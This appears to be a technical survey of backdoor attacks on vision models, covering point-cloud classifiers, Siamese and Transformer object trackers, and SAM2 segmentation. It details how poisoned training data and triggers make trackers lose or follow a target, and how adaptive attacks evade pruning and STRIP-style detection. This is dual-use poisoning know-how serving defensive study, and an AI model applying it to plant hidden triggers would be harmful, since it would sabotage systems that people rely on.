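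The SPBA paper reports that PointCRT detects triggered objects with an AUC of 0.975 for PointBA's ball trigger, 0.958 for IRBA, 0.879 for SPBA and 0.778 for PointBA's rotation trigger. The paper presents SPBA's score as evidence that the attack resists detection, but at 0.879 PointCRT would still catch many of the triggered objects. The rotation trigger may score lowest because it depends on the object's pose, so a random rotation can disable it as easily as it changes the prediction for a clean object. A customer with a finished model also cannot use rotation augmentation, because it is applied during training.

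Later attackers have tried to make triggers that survive corruption, and *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds* (Gao, Xia and Pan, 2025) reports one that does. This resilience should help against preprocessing, but it could make the trigger easier for PointCRT to detect, because PointCRT identifies triggered objects by their unusual resistance to corruption. To avoid detection, a trigger would have to stop working at about the same levels of corruption that change a clean object's label.

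## Making a tracker lose its target: the few-shot attack (FSBA)

Most attacks on point-cloud classifiers force one particular wrong class, but a visual object tracker has no classes to choose from. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022; not the PointBA group) presented FSBA, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on such a tracker. FSBA makes the tracker lose its target when a small pattern appears on the target, even if only in the first frame.

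FSBA is a training-control attack. The experiments cover three Siamese trackers: SiamFC from 2016, SiamRPN++ from 2019 and SiamFC++ from 2020.

### Measuring a lost object

Any wrong box will do for this attacker. Li and colleagues state the two aims in terms of the tracker's average error L, measured against the true boxes:

L(clean videos) ≤ β

L(triggered videos) ≥ L(clean videos) + α

The first line requires the tracker to stay usable, and the second requires the trigger to harm its performance. The definition does not set values for α and β, so the evidence for an attack is the tracker's scores on ordinary benchmarks, measured with and without the trigger.

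Cheng (2023), in *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking*, explains the two usual scores. Precision is the share of frames in which the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true one, measured between their centres. The other score, AUC, depends on overlap, the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. For each threshold between 0 and 1, the evaluator counts the frames whose overlap exceeds it, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. Mathematically, this is the average overlap. (It has nothing to do with the AUC used to rate detectors such as PointCRT.)

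An attack can affect one score more than the other. A box with half the correct width and height, centred on the object, has perfect precision but an overlap of only 0.25. A box of the correct size shifted sideways by half its width has an overlap of 0.33, and on a large object its centre will be more than 20 pixels off.

### Flipping the labels: BOBA

A Siamese tracker does contain a small classifier. Its classification branch scores many candidate boxes in the search region, and during training the boxes near the object's centre have the label +1 and all others −1. In the newer trackers, a regression branch works out the exact position and size of the box. The obvious way to transfer BadNets is to flip the classification labels whenever the trigger is present. Li and colleagues call this the branch-oriented backdoor attack, or BOBA, and use it as a baseline. For a search region x, a template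 z, the true box b and labels y, the loss on a poisoned sample is

ℓ(G(x), z, b, −y) + ℓ(x, G(z), b, −y)

where G pastes the trigger onto the centre of the image. The first term puts the trigger in the search region and the second puts it in the template. Either way, the tracker should learn to score the object as background and the background as the object. The trigger is a black-and-white square covering 1% of the search area, and the attacker poisons 10% of the training samples.

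BOBA works on SiamFC. On OTB100, a benchmark of 100 videos, a trigger in the first frame cuts the AUC from 53.8 to 9.5. On SiamFC++, the AUC only falls from 60.8 to 57.8. A clean SiamFC++ loses more with the same square trigger (64.1 to 59.8), so there is no sign of a backdoor. On SiamRPN++, the trigger has a substantial effect, cutting the AUC from 54.9 to 21.0, although Li and colleagues call BOBA ineffective there too. The bigger problem on that tracker is that the backdoored model scores only 54.9 without the trigger, while a clean model scores 63.2.

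Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the backbone, the network that turns both crops into features. In their plot of SiamFC's features, the triggered frames formed a separate cluster. In the two newer trackers, the triggered frames lay next to their clean versions, so the later layers had little basis for telling them apart. During training, as the loss on the poisoned samples fell, the distance between clean and triggered features grew in SiamFC but stayed level or shrank in the other two.

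The FSBA paper attributes this to the newer trackers having more branches. SiamFC has only a classification branch, SiamRPN++ adds regression, and SiamFC++ adds regression and a third branch for "centreness". BOBA falsifies only the classification labels. Its poisoned samples keep the true box b, so they may even teach the regression branch to ignore the trigger. Consistent with this, at the end of training the trigger changed the regression loss of the BOBA-trained SiamFC++ by 0.031, compared with 0.051 for a clean SiamFC++.

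Three trackers are a small sample, though, and they differ in other ways. The SiamFC++ training recipe freezes the backbone's convolutional layers for the first half of training, which also gives the false labels less time to separate the features.

### Pushing the features apart

FSBA acts on the backbone directly. Li and colleagues define a feature loss, which measures how far the trigger moves the features of both crops:

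L_f = ‖B(x) − B(G(x))‖₁ + ‖B(z) − B(G(z))‖₁

B is the backbone, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two sets of features. Training alternates between steps that increase L_f on a random 10% of the training samples and steps that reduce the ordinary tracking loss on clean samples, so that the tracker still learns to track. The steps that increase L_f use a lower learning rate, between a tenth and a half of the normal one depending on the tracker.

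FSBA needs no false labels, and its formula doesn't specify where the box should go. But the attacker has to add a new loss to the training program, which someone who only contributes videos cannot do. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) describes how attacks on the video segmentation model SAM2 later ran into the same obstacle as BOBA and also overcame it by training the features first.

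If only one of the two crops contains the trigger, that crop's features shift and no longer match the other crop's features at the object. Li and colleagues checked this with heatmaps of the image areas that most influence SiamFC++. In a clean tracker, these areas stayed on the object with or without the trigger, but in the backdoored tracker they moved away from it when one crop contained the trigger. When both crops contained the trigger, the areas were concentrated on the trigger, probably because the two trigger squares have similar features and match each other.

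The size of the shift predicts how well the attack works. Li and colleagues trained SiamFC with different poisoning rates and measured its precision on OTB100 with the trigger in the first frame:

| Poisoning rate | Feature loss L_f | Precision, no trigger | Precision, trigger in first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| 2% | 0.51 | 79.3% | 63.8% |
| 4% | 1.04 | 79.0% | 31.3% |
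| 6% | 1.69 | 75.8% | 19.2% |
| 8% | 4.27 | 77.7% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 8.46 | 76.0% | 11.1% |

The attack already does most of its damage at 6%. Going from 8% to 10% doubles the feature loss but lowers the triggered precision by only another 1.5 points.

### Why one frame can be enough

Most trackers take the template from the first frame and keep it for the rest of the video. A trigger in that frame therefore affects every later comparison, even if the attacker changes no other frame. Li and colleagues also compare tracking to a Markov process, in which each step depends on the one before, and argue that a stronger disturbance to one frame affects more of the frames after it. They did not train for this effect because tracker training uses separate frames instead of whole videos.

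FSBA was tested with the trigger in the first frame only (one-shot mode) and in the first 10% of frames (few-shot mode). The table gives the AUC on OTB100.

| Tracker | Training | No trigger | First frame only | First 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | Clean | 58.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| SiamFC | BOBA | 53.8 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| SiamFC | FSBA | 57.8 | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| SiamRPN++ | Clean | 63.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
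| SiamRPN++ | BOBA | 54.9 | 21.0 | 15.8 |
| SiamRPN++ | FSBA | 55.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| SiamFC++ | Clean | 64.1 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| SiamFC++ | BOBA | 60.8 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| SiamFC++ | FSBA | 62.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 |

FSBA gives its best overall result on SiamFC++, where the backdoor lowers the score on clean videos by 1.4 points and a single triggered frame lowers it by 44. Precision also falls from 84.0% to 25.5%, so in most frames the box has moved off the object's centre, not just changed size.

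Putting the trigger in a single frame harms the backdoored SiamFC++ less on GOT-10k than on LaSOT. On GOT-10k, whose 180 test videos average about 100 frames, it cut the tracker's AUC from 70.5 to 35.8. Putting the trigger in the first 10% of frames cut AUC to 13.3. On LaSOT, whose videos average about 2,500 frames, a single frame with the trigger cut AUC from 49.3 to 16.4. Shorter videos may give the predicted box less time to drift from the target, but the benchmarks also differ in their objects and scenes.

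Li and colleagues describe several outcomes of the attack. The tracker may jump to another object, or its box may grow or shrink. Sometimes it follows the wrong object for a while and then returns, probably because the real object moves back under the box by chance. In other videos the attack fails and the box stays on the target. They don't report how often each outcome occurs, which matters for judging the danger because an oversized box around a pedestrian is a different failure from a box on a lamp post.

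The attack does not depend on one particular trigger pattern. Four different triggers worked on SiamFC++, and larger triggers, up to 4% of the search area, worked better while reducing performance on clean videos barely any further. More varied training data weakened the attack somewhat. When Li and colleagues trained SiamFC++ on four data sets instead of two, the AUC with the trigger in the first 10% of frames rose from 10.7 to 20.8.

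### The cost on SiamRPN++

FSBA harms SiamRPN++ much more when no trigger is present, lowering its AUC from 63.2 to 55.7 on OTB100, from 67.4 to 54.2 on GOT-10k and from 48.8 to 38.4 on LaSOT. The user in *BadNets*, who accepts a network only if it reaches an agreed accuracy, would probably reject this tracker. BOBA harms clean performance at least as much, so the feature loss may not be the cause. The damage is avoidable, since the poison-only attack in *BadTrack* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lowers the same tracker's performance on GOT-10k by only about two points.

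The loss also complicates comparisons between attacks. Cheng lists an AUC drop of 55.4 points for FSBA on SiamRPN++, more than for an adversarial attack that perturbs only the first frame (44.4) or one that perturbs every frame (37.2). The 55.4 is the gap between a clean tracker and the backdoored one on triggered videos. Adding the trigger lowers the backdoored tracker's own AUC by 48.9 points. The remaining 6.5 points come mostly from its poorer tracking even without the trigger, which a victim could notice before any attack.

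### Two videos with a printed pattern

To test the attack in the physical world, Li and colleagues printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed one video of each with a smartphone. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes much smaller than the objects, and by the end of the iPad video it was tracking something else.

With only two videos and no reported scores, the test can show only that the attack is possible. The printed pattern also stays on the object throughout, so the test provides little evidence about a trigger that appears in only one frame. The heatmaps suggest that when the pattern is in both the template and the search region, the tracker will draw a small box around it, and this is roughly what happened. A camera steered by such a box might still keep the person in view, but a robot that judges distance by the size of the box could make a worse mistake, because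 a smaller box would make the person seem further away.

### Colour changes, fine-tuning and pruning

Li and colleagues tested several defences on SiamFC++ with the trigger in the first frame of the OTB100 videos. With no defence, the tracker's precision was 84.0% without the trigger and 25.5% with it.

Randomly changing the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast of each frame left precision with the trigger present below 40%, even at the strongest setting. But the trigger is black and white, so changes in hue or saturation could hardly have affected it, and changes in brightness or contrast preserve its pattern of light and dark squares unless they are extreme. Random noise does disturb the pattern, but it left precision with the trigger present below 30% and made tracking on clean videos worse.

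Fine-tuning helped more. The defender trained the tracker for another 20 epochs on clean samples equal to 5% or 10% of the data, taken either from the original training sets or from GOT-10k. The gap between clean and triggered precision was 58.5 points before fine-tuning and still above 40 afterwards in every case.

Pruning damaged the tracker without removing the backdoor. Removing the 5% of channels that were least active on clean samples cut clean precision to 51.0%, while triggered precision rose only to 26.7%. At 30%, clean precision was 43.3% and triggered precision was 21.7%. Fine-pruning stops removing channels once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%, so a defender following that rule would have stopped almost at once. Li and colleagues report no test of pruning followed by fine-tuning, the combination that worked best for Liu and colleagues on image classifiers.

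Li and colleagues also tried mode connectivity repair, which trains a second model, uses clean data to find a path between the two sets of weights, and takes a model from the middle of that path. Clean precision stayed at 82% or more, but triggered precision fell to 17.3% with 5% clean data and 22.1% with 10%, both lower than without repair. They suspect that repairing the model's response to single frames is not enough to change how it tracks through a whole video. The second model also had a backdoor, so the path between the two may have had little clean behaviour to recover.

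### No target class to search for

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach from all the others. A tracker has only "object" and "background", too few to establish what is usual, and a patch covering the object can make even a clean tracker label it as background. Activation clustering needs training samples sorted by class, but the victim of FSBA has neither the classes nor the attacker's data. STRIP relies on the trigger consistently producing the same answer, whereas FSBA produces many different wrong boxes.

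Li and colleagues did not test any detectors of this kind, reasoning that detecting a backdoor doesn't in itself make the tracker more robust. Cheng describes a version of STRIP that lays an unrelated clean image over the search region and checks whether the tracker's score map stays the same. This suits backdoors that pull the box onto the trigger. It might also catch FSBA when the trigger is in both crops and the tracker fixes on it, but probably not when the trigger was only in the first frame.

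A defender with the tracker's weights could also search for a small patch that moves the backbone's features unusually far, since FSBA trains the backbone to respond to its trigger this way. Li and colleagues did not try such a search. At 10% poisoning, the trigger moved SiamFC's features about 22 times as far as it did in a clean tracker. An attacker could make the search harder by poisoning less. At 4%, the trigger moved the features less than three times as far as in the clean tracker, and one triggered frame still cut precision from 79.0% to 31.3%.

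## Poisoning only the tracker's training videos: BadTrack

BadTrack, like FSBA, is meant to make the tracker lose an object that carries the trigger, but its attacker doesn't have to run the training program, as FSBA's does. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the training videos and their annotations but knows nothing about the tracker's architecture, loss or training algorithm. The poisoned data could reach a victim through a public mirror, which people use when the official download is slow or restricted.

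### How training cuts up a frame

A tracking data set gives the position of one box per frame. It has no labels for "object" and "background", so the training program has to produce them. It picks two frames, crops the template from one and the search region from the other, and centres both crops on the object. For SiamRPN++, the template is a square with side

a = √( (w + p) · (h + p) ), where p = (w + h)/2

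Here w and h are the width and height of the annotated box, and the search region is twice as wide as the template. If the object is a square of width s, the template is 2s wide and the search region is 4s wide, so the object fills a sixteenth of the search region.

The program then compares many candidate boxes in the search region with the annotated box. In MMTracking's *An example of SiameseRPN++*, a published training configuration, a candidate is a positive example if its overlap with the annotated box is at least 0.6 and a negative example if the overlap is below 0.3. *SPM-Tracker* (2019) uses the same thresholds for another Siamese tracker and ignores candidates in between. A box of the right size therefore stays positive until it is shifted sideways by a quarter of the object's width, and becomes negative at a little over half the width. When the two frames come from different videos,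 every candidate is negative.

*Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking* (Ye, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduced OSTrack, a one-stream tracker that has no candidate boxes. OSTrack cuts both crops into small patches and treats each patch of the search region as a possible location of the object. Huang and colleagues count the patches in the template-sized area around the object as positive and the rest of the search region as negative. This is a simplification, because OSTrack learns a map of scores that is highest at the object, but patches far from the object should get low scores either way.

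### Where the trigger lands

BadNets put its trigger in the same corner of every digit image. In a video, the tracked object can be anywhere in the frame, so the effect of a trigger at a fixed position varies from frame to frame.

The trigger helps the attacker only if it is in the background near the object, inside the search region but outside every positive example. The template then stays clean, and the victim's own program labels every training example that contains the trigger as negative. If the trigger is outside the search region, cropping removes it from the tracker's input. If it is on the object, or close enough to fall inside positive examples, it gets into the template and the tracker learns that it belongs to the object, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

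An attacker could also paste the trigger onto the examples after the program has cut them out, and label them negative. Huang and colleagues consider this the most direct adaptation of BadNets, but the examples exist only during training, so a poison-only attacker cannot access them. BOBA has the same limitation.

BadTrack uses four positions: above, below, left and right of the object, each halfway between the edge of the template and the edge of the search region. For the square object, the trigger's centre is 1.5s from the object's centre, a full object's width beyond its edge. The attacker can compute these positions from the annotated box and a rough idea of how trackers crop their frames. The trigger is a small chessboard with side

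0.15 · √(w · h)

so it covers about 2% of the area of the object's box. The attacker adds it to 10% of the training frames.

At test time the attacker moves the chessboard trigger onto the centre of the object. The tracker has learned to associate the trigger with background, so it should score the object as background too. In the experiments, every frame except the first contained the trigger.

### Correct boxes and shifted boxes

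This is the clean-label version, in which every box stays where the annotator drew it. Huang and colleagues compare it with a dirty-label version, which puts the trigger on the object during training and shifts the box to one side by the distance between the trigger and the object in the clean-label version. The box now surrounds empty background, and the object with its trigger lies outside it, so the program labels the object as background.

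The table gives the overlap scores: AUC on LaSOT and average overlap on the validation videos of GOT-10k.

| Tracker | Training data | LaSOT, no trigger | LaSOT, trigger | GOT-10k, no trigger | GOT-10k, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Clean | 47.9 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| SiamRPN++ | Dirty-label | 46.9 | 7.2 | 66.3 | 13.2 |
| SiamRPN++ | Clean-label | 49.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 40.5 |
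| OSTrack | Clean | 68.1 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| OSTrack | Dirty-label | 68.1 | 67.8 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| OSTrack | Clean-label | 68.9 | 17.5 | 86.0 | 35.5 |

The trigger barely affects trackers without a backdoor, so the poisoning causes nearly all of the large drops. Neither version lowers the tracker's score by more than about two points on videos without the trigger.

On SiamRPN++, the dirty-label version is clearly stronger. One likely reason is that its training samples show the chessboard on an object, as in the later attack, whereas the clean-label tracker is trained only with the chessboard on background and has to generalise. On OSTrack, the dirty labels have no effect.

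Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the image each network uses. SiamRPN++ scores each candidate box from a local part of the image, so a false label for that part is hard to contradict. OSTrack computes the features of each patch by comparing it with all the other patches, including those of the template, which they think makes it more robust to labelling errors. Their attention maps fit this explanation. In the dirty-label OSTrack, attention stayed on the object whether or not it carried the trigger, while in the clean-label one the trigger drew attention away. The maps confirm that OSTrack learned nothing from the false boxes, but they do not establish why. The two trackers also differ in training data and training length, and nobody has varied these separately.

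To save time, OSTrack has a module that discards search patches that look like background, but this did not block the clean-label attack. The AUC with the trigger was 17.5 with the module and 20.3 without it. The module acts at three layers and keeps 70% of the patches each time, so about a third remain at the end. The patches with the trigger are background in training, so the network could have dropped them before learning much about them. At test time the module may even help the attacker, because later layers cannot recover a triggered object's patches once they are discarded.

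### Why correct labels cost the attacker so little

In a clean-label attack on an image classifier, the model can learn the target class from the pictures' ordinary content instead of the trigger, and the attacker can alter images of only that class. BadTrack's "target class" is background, which can be a road, a wall or a crowd, so it has no consistent appearance for the model to learn instead. Every frame contains background, so the attacker can poison any frame without changing a label, and a small target class does not limit the poisoning rate. A reviewer who checks the annotations will mostly look at the boxes, which are correct. The chessboard triggers are visible, though, and Huang and colleagues say that hiding them was not their aim.

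The results fully support this only for OSTrack. On the triggered GOT-10k videos, SiamRPN++ kept an average overlap of 40.5 when the attack used correct labels, compared with 13.2 when it used shifted boxes. A more conspicuous trigger can narrow the gap. With a patch of random colours instead of the chessboard, the clean-label attack lowered the AUC of SiamRPN++ on LaSOT to 9.1, while a plain white square lowered it only to 28.1.

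### What the tracker follows instead

In most of the videos that Huang and colleagues describe, OSTrack's bounding box left the object. If something similar was nearby, such as another car in a race, the tracker often switched to it. Sometimes it followed only the half of the object without the trigger.

The attack could fail when the background was plain. The tracker kept following a kite in an empty sky because, even with a chessboard on it, the kite resembled the template more than the sky did. But it lost a white fox on a white background. The backdoor seems to lower the object's score without eliminating it, so the outcome depends on what else is in the search region.

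Accuracy on VOT2018 can understate the damage because the benchmark restarts a tracker each time it loses the target and measures accuracy only on the frames it tracked successfully. Under the clean-label attack on SiamRPN++, accuracy fell only from 0.60 to 0.52, but the benchmark's failure score, where lower is better, rose from 0.27 to 1.94. With shifted boxes, the failure score rose to 7.70.

### Compared with FSBA

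Huang and colleagues compare the dirty-label version of BadTrack with Li and colleagues' published results for FSBA on SiamRPN++. BadTrack needs less access and reduces clean performance far less. On LaSOT without the trigger, the backdoored tracker's AUC was 1.0 point below a clean tracker's with BadTrack and 10.4 points below with FSBA. On GOT-10k, the losses were 2.0 and 13.2 points. With the trigger, the scores were close, at 7.2 for BadTrack and 5.6 for FSBA on LaSOT, and 13.2 and 16.6 on GOT-10k.

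However, the scores with the trigger come from different tests. FSBA's trigger appeared in the first 10% of frames, including the one that supplies the template, while BadTrack's appeared in every frame except that one. FSBA's trigger was also larger, covering 1% of the search area. For a square object, that is about 16% of the object's area, roughly seven times the share BadTrack's trigger covered. The clean-performance figures are easier to compare because the two groups' clean trackers scored within about a point of each other.

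The number of frames with the trigger matters because BadTrack's effect does not last. When Huang and colleagues put the trigger in only the first 1,000 frames after the template, or in every second frame, the attack on OSTrack was much weaker than with the trigger in every frame. Once the trigger disappears, the tracker usually finds the object again if it is still inside the search region. Unlike FSBA, which can spoil the template, BadTrack leaves it clean, so the attacker has to keep the trigger in view. A sticker on a car would do this, but Huang and colleagues tested only digital triggers.

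BadTrack also doesn't let the attacker control where the box goes. Zhang, Pu and colleagues set out to remove this limitation in *TSBA*.

Like dirty-label BadTrack, BOBA relies on false labels, but it cut the AUC of SiamRPN++ on LaSOT from 48.8 to 34.2 even on videos without a trigger. BOBA flips the label of every candidate box, so a poisoned sample teaches the tracker that the whole background is the object. Dirty-label BadTrack labels only one wrong place as the object, and it moves the box for both the regression and classification branches. These differences may explain why it does much less harm to ordinary tracking. In plots of the features from ten videos, the triggered frames lay well apart from the clean ones for both versions of BadTrack. Li and colleagues had needed FSBA's feature loss to get this separation on SiamRPN++, but altering the training data alone can produce it.

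### How much poison, and how large a trigger

Huang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 2% to 30% for the clean-label attack on SiamRPN++. Higher rates generally made the attack stronger, but above 20% the tracker also got worse on clean videos. The default rate of 10% is a large share for someone who only contributes data, because SiamRPN++ trains on four public collections and the 10% applies to their combined data. Contributing a few videos would not be enough, so the attacker would probably need to control a copy of at least one large collection.

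A classifier's input images are all the same size, so BadNets can use a sticker with a fixed number of pixels, but objects in videos range from a few pixels across to most of the frame. When Huang and colleagues fixed the test-time trigger at 10 pixels, the backdoored tracker still performed rather well because the pattern was too small on large objects. At 20 pixels, the pattern covered most of the smaller objects and even a clean tracker's score dropped sharply, so a drop at that size isn't evidence that the backdoor works.

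Scaling the trigger with the object avoids both problems, but a trigger wider than 15% of the object's size degraded the clean tracker more and did not always strengthen the attack. A printed pattern would scale automatically, because it shrinks in the picture along with the object that carries it.

### Defences against BadTrack

Changing the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast of the test frames did not restore the performance of the clean-label SiamRPN++ on VOT2018. Random noise and strong changes in hue and saturation made tracking worse both with and without the trigger.

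Fine-tuning was a more effective defence. Huang and colleagues retrained the tracker for 20 epochs on 5% of the clean data and measured expected average overlap, VOT2018's combined score. With the trigger present, the score rose from 0.075 to about 0.2, compared with 0.368 without the trigger before fine-tuning. They conclude that BadTrack is robust to fine-tuning, but the defence recovered over 40% of the performance lost to the trigger. Fine-tuning on all the clean data did not fully restore the tracker either, and it reduced performance on clean videos. A defender with that much trusted data could train a new tracker with the same effort.

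To test pruning, they switched off up to 132 of OSTrack's least important attention heads. This slightly raised performance with the trigger, though never to a normal level, and lowered performance without the trigger.

The defender's main advantage against a poison-only attack is having the poisoned data, but none of these tests uses it. Huang and colleagues suggest mixing or regenerating the backgrounds of training frames, but did not try it. A search for small patterns that recur in the background of many unrelated videos might find the chessboards, especially as they appear at four predictable positions. The attacker could respond by varying the positions, since any place in the nearby background should work. Activation clustering would be harder than on images, because only a few of the many negative examples from each frame contain the trigger, so the poison would be a very small part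 of the background class.

### DiMP, a tracker that keeps learning

Huang and colleagues also tried the clean-label attack on DiMP, a tracker designed to learn about its object while the video runs (Bhat, Danelljan and colleagues, 2019, *Learning Discriminative Model Prediction for Tracking*). The trigger lowered the poisoned DiMP's AUC on LaSOT only from 54.4 to 49.6, and a clean DiMP's from 55.3 to 54.7.

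In place of a stored template, DiMP computes a small filter f that should respond strongly to the object and weakly to everything around it. It finds the filter by minimising

L(f) = (1/|S|) · Σ ‖r(x ∗ f, c)‖² + ‖λf‖²

over a set S of frames from the current video. Here x is a frame's features, x ∗ f is the map of scores that the filter produces, c is the object's position, and r measures how far the scores are from the desired ones. The last term keeps the filter's weights small. DiMP starts with 15 altered copies of the first frame. Whenever it finds the object with enough confidence, it adds the new frame to S, which holds up to 50, and it normally refines the filter every 20 frames.

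This design could weaken BadTrack in two ways. First, DiMP crops all its training frames at about five times the object's size, rather than dividing them into a small template and a larger search region, so a trigger beside the object can appear in the frames that build the filter as well as in those that test it. The network can then learn to treat the chessboard as background when the current video shows it there, which makes a permanent rule less necessary. Second, the first frame of the attacker's video has no chessboard, so nothing in it specifically trains the initial filter to reject one. If DiMP then finds the triggered object with enough confidence, it adds that frame to S with the chessboard marked as part of the object, and the next refinement makes the filter less likely to reject the chessboard.

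Huang and colleagues mention both the different cropping and the online learning, but their experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Running the poisoned DiMP with its online updates switched off would separate them. Bhat and colleagues ran that comparison on a clean DiMP, where the updates added about two points of AUC. The attack was also designed for trackers with a template and a search region, so an attacker who adapted it to DiMP might do better. Choosing DiMP for its resistance also means accepting lower accuracy on ordinary videos, since its AUC on LaSOT is about 13 points below OSTrack's.

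## Steering a tracker or erasing its mask: targeted attacks and SAM2

BadTrack and FSBA make a tracker lose its object, but neither lets the attacker decide where the bounding box goes next. In a targeted attack, the attacker makes the box jump to the trigger and follow it, grow or shrink, or drift along a chosen path.

An attacker can steer a tracker without a backdoor. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) presents targeted perturbations that mislead clean Siamese trackers and work across videos and networks. However, the attacker has to add them to the digital frames, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be printed.

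### TAT: a trigger in both crops

TAT (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a training-control attack that makes trackers follow the trigger itself. Cheng's thesis describes the attack in full.

A Siamese tracker looks for whatever resembles its template, so the attacker puts a trigger in both the template and the search region. The training labels for the search region form a map, which the attacker replaces with

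M(x, y) = 1 at the trigger's position, 0 everywhere else

The real object is still in the picture but now counts as background. The tracker learns to look for the trigger whenever the template contains it.

A generator network produces the trigger from the image patch it will cover, and the attacker blends it in faintly, at a strength of 0.2 for SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++ and 0.1 for STARK, a Transformer tracker. Because the trigger depends on the patch, the template and the search region carry different triggers. A contrastive loss therefore pulls the features of the two triggered crops together and pushes the template's features away from those of clean search regions. The attacker also trains on correctly labelled samples with the trigger only in the template, so that a triggered template alone does little harm.

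The table gives results on OTB100. The AUC columns measure overlap with the real object. The last two columns give the share of frames in which the box's centre was within 20 pixels of the trigger's centre, with the trigger in both crops.

| Tracker | AUC, clean tracker | AUC, TAT, no trigger | AUC, TAT, trigger in template only | Box on trigger, clean tracker | Box on trigger, TAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
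| SiamRPN++ | 65.1 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 15.4% | 97.8% |
| SiamFC++ | 66.5 | 66.2 | 58.9 | 18.9% | 99.8% |
| STARK | 65.8 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 0.6% | 99.8% |

Both the double trigger and the contrastive loss are essential. When Cheng trained SiamRPN++ without either one, the box landed on the trigger in only about 3% of frames. Leaving out the template-only samples raised success to 99.9%, but the AUC then fell to 38.0 when only the template contained a trigger.

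TAT controls the box's position better than its size. On SiamFC++, the box was nearly always centred on the trigger, but its average overlap with the trigger was only 56.1%. The false labels train only the classification branch, so the regression branch never learns to fit a box around the trigger.

In these tests the trigger was 40 pixels from the centre of the search region, which is 255 pixels wide for SiamRPN++. Trackers lower the scores of places far from the centre, because objects rarely move far between frames. With the trigger 80 pixels away, success on SiamRPN++ fell to 40.2%. But once the box has jumped to the trigger, the next search region is centred there, and the same penalty lowers the real object's score. In a test with a printed trigger, the box moved from a person to the sheet of paper and stayed there while the paper tilted and turned. The experimenters had added the trigger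 to the template digitally, whereas an attacker in the street would have to get it into the first frame as well.

Fine-pruning disabled the basic version of TAT, and a version of STRIP for trackers detected it. Cheng then built an adaptive attack. Before training on poisoned samples, it switches off the half of the last layer's channels that are least active on clean images, which forces the trigger to use the same channels as ordinary objects. It also trains the tracker to ignore the trigger when another image is overlaid on the search region, as in a STRIP test. The combined version still put the box on the trigger in 92.4% of frames, with a clean AUC of 63.8.

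The adaptive attack also evaded spectral-signatures detection, but the test used 50 clean and 50 poisoned samples. The defence assumes that poisoned samples are a minority, so its failure on an even split is weak evidence that the attack would evade it when they are.

### Steering with poisoned videos alone

*Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025; not the BadNets group) presents an attack that steers the tracker's box without changing the training program. In the dirty-label version, the attacker moves the annotated box to the trigger, so the tracker learns that the trigger is the object. In the clean-label version, the attacker leaves the box correct and places the trigger over the object, so the tracker learns the trigger as part of the object's appearance, the reverse of clean-label BadTrack.

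The attacker poisons either random frames from many videos or every frame of a video. The table shows the results for SiamFC++ on GOT-10k. A size ratio near 1 means the box keeps its proper size, and the attacker uses the settings 0.90 and 1.10 to try to shrink and enlarge it, respectively. The slope describes the path of the box, which the attacker tries to hold still or move at a chosen angle.

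| Training data | Size ratio, setting 0.90 | Size ratio, setting 1.10 | Slope, box held still | Slope, setting 0.2 | Slope, setting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.051 | 1.071 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| Random frames, dirty-label | 0.743 | 1.544 | 0.004 | 0.166 | 0.276 |
| Random frames, clean-label | 1.002 | 1.351 | 0.008 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Whole video, dirty-label | 0.732 | 1.781 | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.291 |
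| Whole video, clean-label | 0.728 | 1.733 | 0.004 | 0.167 | 0.291 |

The clean tracker barely reacts to the settings, so the poisoning causes nearly all of the effect. The attacker's control is imperfect, since a setting of 0.4 gives a slope of at most 0.29. The attacker can also aim to shrink and move the box at once. In that case, the clean-label attack with whole videos raised the overlap score from 0.190 to 0.538.

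When the labels are correct, poisoning random frames works much less well than poisoning whole videos, probably because training pairs usually come from the same video. If the attacker alters one frame in ten at random, only about one pair in a hundred has the trigger in both crops. In the other pairs, the tracker can match the object by its ordinary appearance, so it learns little about the trigger. Poisoning a whole video puts the trigger in both crops of every pair drawn from it. TAT achieves the same thing by controlling the training. On SiamRPN++ and OTB100, the clean-label attack with random frames never produced a slope above 0.051 in any setting.

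Some cells in the published tables look like misprints. In one, the size ratio for a clean SiamRPN++ is 0.120, next to a value of 1.114. In another, the ratio is 1.736 for an attack that should shrink the box, though it is 0.848 at a weaker setting. The slopes for SiamRPN++ on GOT-10k are identical for random frames and whole videos at every setting, which suggests a copying error. The SiamFC++ figures above show no such problems.

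TSBA, the attack of Zhang and colleagues, is also poison-only. It attaches triggers to the object and to a chosen part of the background. A contrastive loss makes the triggers more effective, and a total variation loss, which penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, helps make them less conspicuous. The contrastive loss may, as in TAT, make the tracker match one triggered place with another. Zhang and colleagues report that TSBA significantly degrades Siamese trackers, Transformer trackers and trackers that use temporal information, and that it outperforms earlier attacks. Lower tracking scores show that the box left the object, but they do not measure whether it went where the attacker wanted.

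### Why ordinary poisoning fails on SAM2

Some attackers want the object to disappear instead. *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking* (2026) describes a backdoor that lets an object with the trigger evade systems that track many objects at once. Video segmentation models output a mask that marks the object's pixels in every frame, so the equivalent attack makes the model output an empty mask.

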